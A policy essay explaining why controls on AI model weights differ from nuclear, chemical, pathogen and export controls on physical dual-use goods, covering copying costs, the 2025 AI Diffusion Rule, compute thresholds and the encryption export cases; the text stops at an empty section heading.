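# Why controls on AI models and other information goods differ from controls on physical dual-use goods

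## What controls on physical goods rely on

A dual-use good has both legitimate civilian uses and seriously harmful ones. Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint-pen ink, but one reaction turns it into mustard gas. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Governments list such goods, license the people who hold or ship them, count them, and send inspectors to check the count, but seldom ban them outright.

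AI models now raise a similar worry. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests left open the possibility that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But an AI model is a computer file, and the established regimes were developed for materials and equipment.

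### Four control regimes

Nuclear safeguards are the most elaborate controls on physical goods. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA says the aim is to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early. A state declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and inspectors check both on site. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares the work to a bank audit. The inspector compares a facility's records with the state's reports, then confirms that the material is there by counting items, weighing them and measuring their radiation. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits, and environmental samples can pick up traces of undeclared plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Each yearly cycle ends with a formal conclusion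 on whether states are keeping their obligations, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*. The number of places is small enough to make this practical. The IAEA has about 275 inspectors in regular deployment for some 1,300 facilities and other locations, and in 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a much larger industry, so its drafters sorted chemicals partly by how much peaceful use they have. In the *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate in The Hague, Schedule 1 lists substances with little or no permitted use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and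 is now a raw material for plastics. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), member states declare facilities that handle these chemicals above threshold amounts, and inspectors routinely check the declarations. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year at a plant. Britain files detailed declarations on its plant sites every year, according to guidance from DESNZ, the energy department, and most of the declared industrial sites are open to inspection. The convention also restricts transfers of scheduled chemicals between countries, as the WTO notes, and requires members to destroy their existing weapons. By the NACWC's figures, members declared about 72,300 tonnes of weapons and 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work.

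Rules on dangerous pathogens are mostly national, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but doesn't provide a body to inspect for violations. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates a list of viruses, bacteria and toxins, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. A laboratory must register before it can hold any of them, and the FBI screens everyone who will have access. The laboratory must also keep an inventory, get approval before sending a sample elsewhere, and immediately report any theft, loss or release.

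Export licensing controls goods at the border. An exporter looks an item up on a control list, tells the licensing authority who will receive it and for what purpose, and waits for permission. Customs officers can inspect the shipment. The main international forum for dual-use goods in general is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states formed in 1996. It adopts its control lists by consensus, and members apply them through their own laws. The American list has over 3,000 items. *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Wassenaar as "built for the hardware age". At first, the arrangement covered software mainly when it accompanied controlled equipment.

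### What the four have in common

All four regimes lean on a few facts about matter that hardly needed stating when their designers drew them up.

Controls on physical goods rely on the goods, or a necessary ingredient, being scarce. Weapons-grade uranium, for example, does not occur in nature and has to be enriched. Scarcity is a matter of degree, however, and industry makes the chemicals listed in Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention in large quantities. For these chemicals, the convention's checks exclude small quantities and are light for large ones.

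Physical goods are also in only one place at a time, so a seal on a building's door can help control a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride inside. Moving the cylinder takes a vehicle and usually some paperwork, and even smuggling leaves traces. For example, *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of AI chips.

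A thief who steals a kilogram of material also leaves the owner with a kilogram less, and a careful enough measurement will show the loss. If the police recover the material, the thief has none of it left.

Finally, replacement is slow and expensive. A state that loses a shipment of centrifuge parts to customs has to find another supplier, and the second attempt gives investigators another chance to catch it. A physical control can therefore be worth having even if some transfers get through, because it can still keep the total low. Incinerating a stock while inspectors watch also removes it permanently.

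### Information goods

An information good, such as software, a design file or a trained model, consists of information, so a copy is as useful as the original. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian wrote in *Information Rules* (1999) that information is costly to produce and cheap to reproduce. Almost the whole expense falls on the first copy, and the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit, is close to zero.

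Economists call information goods non-rival because one party can use them without leaving less for others. Any number of firms can work from the same set of instructions at once, whereas two firms cannot use the same lathe at the same moment. The cost of writing the instructions also does not rise with the number of users. This idea is central to Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), a founding paper of modern growth theory.

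Romer distinguished rivalry from excludability, which is the owner's ability to keep other people from using a good. Whether a good is rival depends on what kind of thing it is, while excludability depends on law and technology. An encrypted television broadcast, for example, is non-rival, yet people without the key cannot watch it. No statute can make a model rival, so a regulator who wants to keep a model from certain people can rely only on exclusion, which has to hold for every copy. A developer that fails to guard one copy may lose control of the model, whereas a state that fails to guard one tonne of a chemical loses control of only that tonne.

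### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

Someone who steals or downloads an AI model copies its weights. These are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture (the plan of its calculations), make up a working system. Training sets these numbers and accounts for most of the cost of developing a model.

A developer can offer a model to the public without releasing its weights. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users send requests over a network and receive text, code or other answers. Bengio and colleagues distinguish several grades of such access, from a chat application, through an interface that lets other software send requests, to a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on their own examples. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's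 R1. People often call these models "open source", but their developers usually withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

Regulators can ask for different controls on a hosted model than on an openly released one. The provider of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, correct a fault for all users at once, or close an account. A chemical company can't do any of this with a drum of chemicals it has already sold, so in this respect a hosted model is easier to control than a physical good. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control. Users run the model on their own machines, where nobody monitors them, and those with the skill can remove its safeguards through further training. Open weights also let users adapt the model to a neglected language, study its flaws, or use it on medical records that they would not send to another company's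 server.

Openly released models include strong, recent ones. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

### What it takes to copy a model

Take a model with one trillion parameters (for this purpose, another word for weights), each stored in 8 bits. The size of the file is

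1,000,000,000,000 × 8 bits = 8 × 10¹² bits = 1 terabyte.

A network link that carries 10 gigabits per second, an unremarkable speed in a data centre, moves it in

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes if the link runs at full speed. On a household connection of 100 megabits per second the same file would take about 22 hours.

Storing each parameter in 8 bits is a choice. Our World in Data gives roughly 700 gigabytes for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, or 32 bits per parameter. At 8 bits, the file would be 175 gigabytes. Today's largest models may have well over a trillion parameters. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, an outside guess, links Anthropic's Mythos 5 to a model with about 10 trillion. At 8 bits, a model of that size would take two and a quarter hours to send over the fast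 link.

Training a large AI model costs far more than copying it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. The run used about 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, the equivalent of running 200,000 chips nonstop for about seven weeks. Large cloud companies charge about ten cents a gigabyte for data that leaves their servers, so sending a one-terabyte copy of a model costs about $100, or one five-millionth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The training estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI and could be well off, but that hardly affects the comparison.

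Even the $490 million figure excludes much of what the original developer paid. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went into the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The paper found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, with final runs taking 23% of the spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Costs have also been rising. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, finds that the most expensive training run costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes, including serving its customers, in the third quarter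 of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

These sums are what the first developer pays, and a rival who starts later may pay less. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that learns the answer from publications, rumours or the leader's own model can skip much of the search. Their evidence on whether this happens is thin, and MiniMax's figures fit the idea while Z.ai's do not. Still, their argument suggests that a model is less certain than an enrichment plant to be costly to make again, even when nobody has stolen anything.

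### Five differences

Compared with the goods that the four regimes were designed for, a model differs in five respects.

1. Copying is nearly costless. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, and the owner goes on using it, perhaps without noticing anything.

2. Leakage is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once its weights are public. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and that is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who kept the file can post it again or pass it on privately.

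3. There is no inventory to audit. Material accountancy, the practice of checking the measured stock of a material against the records, works because a missing kilogram shows up as a shortfall. An inspector who finds a model's weights exactly where they should be has learned nothing about whether a second set exists in another country.

4. Capability reaches people through outputs. Someone who wants a controlled chemical has to take delivery of it. Someone who wants a piece of attack software from a hosted model needs only the answer, and the controlled item itself never moves. Outputs in large numbers can even carry over part of the model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Anthropic has disclosed, as Denain and Wu relate, that MiniMax drew over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude in this way.

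5. Users can reach a hosted model from anywhere. Export licensing assumes that something travels from the seller to the buyer and that an officer can stand in between. CSIS makes the contrast directly: officers can inspect a shipment of microelectronics at the border, and have no ready equivalent for intangible goods and services.

The problems on this list affect some models more than others. Once weights are public, the first three apply fully, and there is little point in checking who sends requests to the developer's own server. With a hosted model, the daily concern is outputs and remote users, while the weights may sit in a few guarded data centres. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they add that data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. For closed models, leakage was therefore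 still a threat rather than a documented event at that date, and the case for taking it seriously rests on how harmful and irreversible a single leak would be.

### Where the division blurs

Some physical goods copy themselves. A thief who takes a trace of a bacterial culture can grow more of it without changing the laboratory's count of vials, so pathogen inventories share much of the weakness that a count of files would have. Some pathogens can also be made without a living sample, and rules on who may hold a vial do not cover that route. In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer reported making infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA they ordered from a commercial supplier.

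The designs for physical goods can be copied without taking the goods themselves. In the 1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, and Urenco lost no centrifuges. Khan's network later sold enrichment technology to other countries, including Libya. Export law has long tried to cover this kind of loss, and the United States makes no legal distinction between tangible and intangible transfers of controlled technology, as CSIS reports. But files do not pass through a border post where officials could inspect them.

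Even with centrifuge drawings, Pakistan needed years of work and many foreign purchases, from special steel to vacuum equipment, to enrich uranium. Licensing officers could in principle have stopped each purchase. A set of AI model weights is much closer to a finished product because no secret manufacturing stage remains.

Running a model does require chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model from the example above needs at least 13 of them to hold its weights, and in practice two servers with eight chips each. Chips are rival goods, because the time a chip spends on one request can't be used for another. They are also scarce. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for aiming controls at compute, the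 processing power chips supply: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, unlike a trained model.

How much this helps depends on what a regulator is trying to prevent. Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate uses a rental price of about $2 an hour for each H100, so renting sixteen costs around $32 an hour. A small group with a copy of the weights and a single harmful project could afford that. Serving millions of people or training a successor takes so many chips that they are hard to hide.

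## Defining the controlled item

A law has to identify a good before officials can license, count or inspect it. Chemists can identify a chemical in a laboratory, but nobody has an equally firm way to describe a dangerous AI model. Rule-writers have so far relied on stand-ins, such as the medium that carries the information or the amount of computing used to produce it.

### How a list describes a chemical

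Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that is one reaction away from mustard gas, by name and by registry number 111-48-8, which chemists everywhere use only for that molecule. The entry for sarin covers any compound with the same phosphorus core, a carbon chain of up to ten atoms at one position, and one of four small groups at another. A chemist who replaces one piece of the molecule with a similar piece is therefore still making a listed substance.

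Controls on physical goods can also depend on concentration. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention need not declare a mixture that contains 30 per cent or less of thiodiglycol or of any Schedule 3 chemical. Similarly, nuclear inspectors class uranium as highly enriched once the isotope uranium-235 makes up 20 per cent of it.

The table also gives two thresholds for the yearly amount at a plant. A member must declare the activity above the lower threshold, and the plant is open to routine inspection above the higher one.

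| Chemical | Schedule | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent | 2 | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Amiton, an abandoned pesticide | 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Thiodiglycol | 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Phosgene | 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The limits are far lower for Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for medical or research purposes without declaring it, and a country may hold no more than one tonne.

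Two laboratories on opposite sides of a dispute should agree on whether a sample is thiodiglycol and how concentrated it is. Even so, the Chemical Weapons Convention does not rely on its schedules of chemicals being complete. Article II treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This "general purpose criterion" covers chlorine, which is on no schedule, and poisons that nobody has invented yet. The schedules mainly guide inspections. Members did not amend them until 2019, the year after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England.

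### Why a model has no such description

A regulator can identify a file exactly by its hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from its contents. But changing one weight out of a trillion produces a new hash and leaves the model's behaviour practically the same. Developers also change weights for ordinary reasons, such as fine-tuning a model for a customer or quantizing it (rounding the weights so that each takes up fewer bits). Comparing two sets of weights can often show that one model descends from the other. It can't identify a model that someone else trained from scratch to have the same abilities, whereas the sarin entry covers closely related chemicals as well as sarin itself.

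Quantity matters less for model weights than for chemicals. Ten tonnes of a precursor make ten times as much poison as one tonne, but a second copy of a model doesn't let its holder do anything new and is useful only if the holder has more chips to run it on. Any quantity threshold for weights would therefore have to be a single copy.

A model also has no harmful fraction that someone could measure as a percentage, because the same ability to find flaws in a program can help its owner repair them or an attacker exploit them.

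### "Required" and "specially designed"

Export lawyers faced part of this problem long before AI, with blueprints and machine-tool software. They tied the information to a physical item already on the control list. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has examined what this approach means for AI.

Software is controlled if a list names it and gives its technical parameters, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that put it on the list. The Wassenaar lists limit "required" to the portion of the information that is "peculiarly responsible" for that performance. A trained model could count as either software or technology. The definition of technology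 covers technical data, and its examples include formulae, tables and models.

Suppose a defence company trains an image model on its own labelled sonar recordings so that a listed underwater vehicle can recognise mines. The case for controlling the model is straightforward because the company designed it for the vehicle. A general language model, by contrast, can explain both centrifuge bearings and tax law. It may help someone build a centrifuge, but nobody designed it for that, and it is hard to say which portion of its weights is peculiarly responsible for any given capability.

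SIPRI suggests looking for signs of intended use at each stage of development. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely meet the "required" test. Training data give clearer evidence of intended use once people select and label them for a purpose, and many arms producers build their own data sets, which makes classification easier. The method does not work for off-the-shelf models that their makers intended for general use. SIPRI concludes that export controls cannot cover every transfer of such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. States also differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", so the same file may need a licence in one country but not in another.

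The lists include some software in its own right. CSIS mentions programs for computer-aided chip design and "intrusion software", tools for breaking into computers. The intrusion software entry shows how slowly such controls develop. Wassenaar members agreed on it in 2013 and revised it in December 2017 after critics warned that it could cover tools and information needed to defend networks. The United States published its own version only in October 2021. Because Wassenaar works by consensus, Russia can block any new entry, which is a serious obstacle to SIPRI's proposal that members list particular sensitive uses of AI, such as facial recognition.

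An entry written by a single country can be quicker, but it still has to be narrow to be enforceable. In January 2020 the United States listed software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, but only if the software had a graphical interface for marking objects and several other specified functions. An exporter can check a product against that description, but it excludes nearly all AI.

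### Intended use and published information

Governments fill some of the gaps with catch-all controls, which work roughly like the general purpose criterion for chemicals. An unlisted item needs a licence if it is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a legal analysis, explains that American end-use rules also cover unlisted items.

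The catch-all works for a model when the customer is identifiable and its plans are discoverable, as when a missile laboratory orders a customised system. It works poorly when a company supplies a general model to thousands of customers who have not yet decided what to do with it. The quantity ordered can make an exporter suspicious when a small trading firm wants forty tonnes of a precursor, but not when a customer wants one copy of a model. SIPRI adds that authorities seldom see electronic transfers and have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

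The largest gap in coverage is deliberate, as controls generally exempt basic scientific research and anything "in the public domain". The Wassenaar definition of that term covers technology or software made available without restrictions on its further dissemination, and copyright alone does not count as a restriction. The exemption protects scholarship and spares officials from licensing information that anyone can already obtain.

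For physical goods the exemption costs little, because somebody still has to build what the publication describes. Published weights are ready to run.

### Encryption in a book and on a disk

The United States has already had to draw this boundary for encryption software. Until 1996 it classed most strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code, the form of a program that people write and read, for several encryption programs. The department answered that the book was in the public domain and that he could export it freely. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. The department ruled that the disk was a defence article and needed a licence, because each program was in its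 own file and a user could easily turn it into working software.

Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case, accepting that the government was regulating what the disk could do and not the ideas on it. That reasoning is coherent, because a person with the book had to type or scan the code before it would run. But this took only modest work, as supporters of the encryption program PGP showed in 1997. They legally exported its source code as printed books totaling more than 6,000 pages, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

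A second case had the opposite outcome. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, and the State Department told him in the early 1990s that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. The district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning that it required people to get official permission before speaking. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one.

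The Bernstein cases did less to establish that the First Amendment covers source code than CSIS claims. The appeals court withdrew its panel's opinion a few months after issuing it so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export controls before any rehearing took place. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the controls.

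By then the government was already loosening the controls. A presidential order of November 1996 moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The order justified the remaining controls by the software's "functional capacity", and the new rules still left printed code uncontrolled. From January 2000 anyone could post publicly available encryption source code online after notifying the government. CEPA, a Washington think tank, judges that it was clear before the loosening began that the controls had made internet users abroad less secure and hurt American competitiveness, with little evidence that they worked.

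The case shows that if a rule defines the controlled item by its medium, the only barrier it creates is the work of moving the information to another medium. When that work is easy, the rule mostly stops people who obey it, such as companies with products to sell.

Some of the parallels between encryption and model weights are weak, although critics of AI controls often cite encryption as a warning. CEPA names the Center for Data Innovation among these critics. A large model is too long to export as a book. At 3,000 characters to a page and two characters to a byte, the one-terabyte model from the previous section would fill about 670 million pages. A competent programmer could also write an encryption program from a textbook, so the knowledge was available abroad regardless of US controls on disks, but a textbook on neural networks does not let its reader reproduce a model that cost hundreds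 of millions of dollars to train.

The free-speech argument is also less certain for weights. The Bernstein panel relied on cryptographers' use of source code to explain ideas to one another, and it declined to say that all software is expressive. Weights are numbers set by a training process, and nobody can read them as an argument. A court might still protect their publication, but it would have to go beyond the panel's reasoning.

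Finally, strong encryption mainly protects its users, and its spread made online banking and private messages safer. There is no similar reason to expect the spread of a model that gives real help to someone making a pathogen to be harmless. The history of encryption is good evidence that information spreads despite controls, but weaker evidence about whether slowing that spread is worthwhile.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

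The Biden administration added model weights to the American export control list in its last week, in January 2025. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for them. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so the Bureau grouped weights with blueprints and manuals instead of with software, which has the letter D.

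The Bureau chose to control a model's weights rather than its other parts because developers often publish the architecture and supporting code, or rivals can reconstruct them. Producing a new set of weights requires a full training run. The Bureau also cited how easily stolen weights can be copied.

According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, the entry covered the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Sending such weights to any country would need a licence. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries could use an exception if they stored the weights under specified security measures, and the Bureau would normally refuse licences to everyone else.

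The drafters also tried to cover copies and variants. According to the text of *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the rule claimed jurisdiction over weights that a foreign company had trained on chips subject to American controls, and it expressly included foreign-made models that someone had later fine-tuned or quantized. This is the closest the rule came to the sarin entry, which also covers related chemicals.

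A closed model that started from an open one had a test of its own. It came under control if the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. Take an open model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations behind it. A company could add about 6.7 × 10²⁵ more, a third of the original run, and keep the result outside the control, because the addition would come to

6.7 × 10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10²⁶ + 6.7 × 10²⁵) ≈ 25 per cent.

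### How a compute threshold ages

The Bureau used training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. This proxy is useful to an enforcer because a developer knows the figure before training ends, an auditor can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. According to Perkins Coie, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models when the rule appeared, so the rule covered no existing model.

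That did not last long. The Grok 4 training run, which Epoch AI puts at about 246 million H100 hours, shows how quickly the largest models passed the line. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the run achieved a third of that, it used

246,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × ⅓ × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations,

or three times the threshold, for a model that xAI released six months after the rule. As budgets grow, a fixed line that once marked out the frontier comes to cover ordinary commercial products.

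A given ability takes less compute to produce each year, so the threshold also begins to miss models it was meant to cover. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, what took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 takes about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, an eighth of the threshold. The estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, but a slower rate would only delay the problem. Distillation adds to it, because a small model trained on a large one's outputs can gain abilities beyond what its own training compute would suggest.

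Between 1996 and 2002, the United States raised its licensing threshold for computers going to civilian buyers in countries such as China from 7,000 to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second, because ordinary machines kept overtaking it. Raising a threshold is easy when the only problem is that too many products exceed it. A single compute threshold for AI is harder to adjust because it would have to rise to exempt ordinary products but fall to cover capable models trained with less compute, and it cannot do both.

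The 2025 rule partly remedied this by exempting any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. If the best open-weight model performed as well as one would expect of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. The threshold therefore rose with open releases at home and with foreign availability, meaning the existence of comparable items outside the controlling state's reach. The rule did not address efficient models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

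### The exemption for open weights

The rule did not cover open-weight models, and the Bureau said it generally excluded published material from its controls. A developer would have needed a licence to send a controlled model's weights to one company in Brazil, but not to post them publicly for the whole world. The guidelines for data centres also stated that they did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights.

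There are good reasons not to control published model weights. Officials need to assess the recipient before licensing an export, and a public download has no specific recipient. Once weights are public, a rule against exporting them burdens law-abiding companies and keeps the weights from hardly anyone. A ban on publication would also directly raise the free-speech question. Open models have large benefits too. Partly for that reason, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, proposed in 2024 that the government monitor the models' risks and compare them with set thresholds before changing its approach. CEPA notes that NTIA advised against restricting the open models of the time but wanted to keep the ability to do so.

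Still, the exemption leaves the most easily obtained copies uncontrolled. Someone who cannot get a capable closed model will download an open one, and the best open models trail the best closed ones by months. The control can therefore at most preserve that lead, and its length depends on what other developers, including those in China, publish.

Cremean is more sceptical. She argues that many controls on AI software would fail the test for listing an emerging technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and that agencies have held back for that reason. Under the Act, regulators must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. Her argument is strongest for algorithms and models that are already public. For the weights of an unreleased model with no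 foreign equal, all three factors could favour a control, though perhaps only for a while.

American officials drew the same boundary again in August 2026, when they finished a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release. The framework apparently excludes open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told the industry they might extend the framework to these models.

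### Whether the rule is still in force

Published accounts disagree about what happened to the AI Diffusion Rule, largely because they date from different points in the process of ending it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. It issued two versions of the statement, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one.

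A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that the rule remained legally in effect because the department had not completed the formal steps to withdraw it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the rule, effective 19 November 2026, and states that the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, confirms that entry 4E091 is gone, although a few provisions on chips remain. The American list therefore no longer has an entry specifically for the weights of advanced models, and because the rule was never enforced, nobody can say from experience how well such an entry would have worked.

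### What a rule could name instead

A future rule could again define the controlled item as the model's weights. This definition identifies a specific object, a file, and covers its sale to a foreign company, its transfer to an overseas data centre, or an employee carrying a copy abroad. It does not cover people who use a hosted model without receiving the file, and the 2025 rule imposed no new limits on such use. The definition also needs a second test to determine which weights are controlled, so it shares that test's weaknesses.

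Defining the controlled item as the running model, a service that somebody operates, would cover people who use the model remotely. The rule could require the operator to check customers or keep safeguards switched on, and it would still apply however often the operator retrained the model. But it would not reach a person who runs a downloaded copy at home, because there is no provider to regulate. Lawyers also disagree about whether remote use of a model is an export.

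Only a model's outputs fit the old tests fairly well. A working procedure for making a nerve agent can be "required" technology whether an engineer or a model wrote it, and an official can compare it with an existing list. Defining the controlled item by output would leave ordinary answers uncontrolled. But it would miss harm that builds up from many answers that seem harmless, and it would apply only once the dangerous text exists.

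The remaining option is to define the item by tested capability. For example, the control could cover any model that raises novices' success at a specified laboratory task by a stated amount. This definition is the closest to the actual concern. It would include a small, efficient model that falls below a compute threshold and exclude a huge model that is good only at translation. It also would not become outdated as the price of computing changes.

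A model's capabilities are hard to measure. Results depend on how skilfully the testers prompt the model, what tools they give it and how long they let it work, so a low score may only mean that they did not try hard enough. Later fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that the first test missed. Two competent teams may therefore disagree about what a model can do, whereas two chemists would agree on whether a sample is thiodiglycol. A developer also cannot know the result until it has trained the model, when the weights already exist and can be stolen.

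A law can use both compute and capability to define which models it controls. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the provider may argue that its model does not, and the European Commission may designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. Chemical controls are similar, in that inspectors use tonnage to decide where to look, while whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. For AI models, the law could use a compute threshold to determine which developers must test their models and secure the weights before training ends, and then use the test results to determine what to restrict. The threshold would still need regular revision, but an outdated threshold does less damage if it only triggers testing than if it defines the controlled item, as long as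 regulators can also order tests of models that fall below it.

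## Accounting for copies and guarding them

Once a law identifies the controlled item, officials have to know who holds it and notice when some of it goes missing. Material accountancy does this for nuclear material, but it cannot detect the copying of a file, so an AI developer has to guard its copies and monitor who accesses them instead. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens face a similar problem, and their regulators have already shifted partly from counting samples to guarding them.

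### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into "material balance areas" so that staff can measure everything that crosses each boundary. The operator records each transfer and, usually once a year, measures everything in each area. A national authority reports the results to the IAEA, whose inspectors check them independently.

The IAEA calls the difference between the books and the measured stock "material unaccounted for":

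material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts include anything the plant produces, and shipments include waste that staff have measured and thrown away. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 48 kg and measures 101.2 kg at the end:

100 + 50 − 48 − 101.2 = 0.8 kg

How serious a gap between the recorded and measured amounts of plutonium is depends on the plutonium's form. If it sits in sealed containers that staff can count, the gap should be zero, and anything else needs an explanation. If it is a powder or a liquid, a small gap is normal because instruments are inexact and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors then ask whether measurement error could explain the gap.

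They also compare the gap with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, so the gap in the example is a tenth of a significant quantity. Ten such gaps in a row would add up to a full one, so inspectors also add up the results of successive periods.

Inspectors have to find a loss before the thief can use the material. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into finished bomb components takes seven to ten days, and that starting from plutonium in spent fuel takes one to three months. The agency's detection goals roughly follow these times (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium and within three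 months for spent fuel, though it can relax these goals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. A yearly stocktake is too slow for either goal, so inspectors also visit between stocktakes.

Inspectors' seals help show whether someone has opened a container, but don't keep anyone out. The simplest kind is a numbered device on a loop of wire, which inspectors cut off and check. Electronic seals monitor a fibre-optic loop, log each opening and closing, and protect the log with cryptography. Inspectors have to examine the container and the loop as well as the seal, since an intact seal proves little if someone has cut through the back of the box. A broken seal or a failed camera doesn't prove theft, so the IAEA measures the material again to find out whether any is missing.

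### The same sum for a copied file

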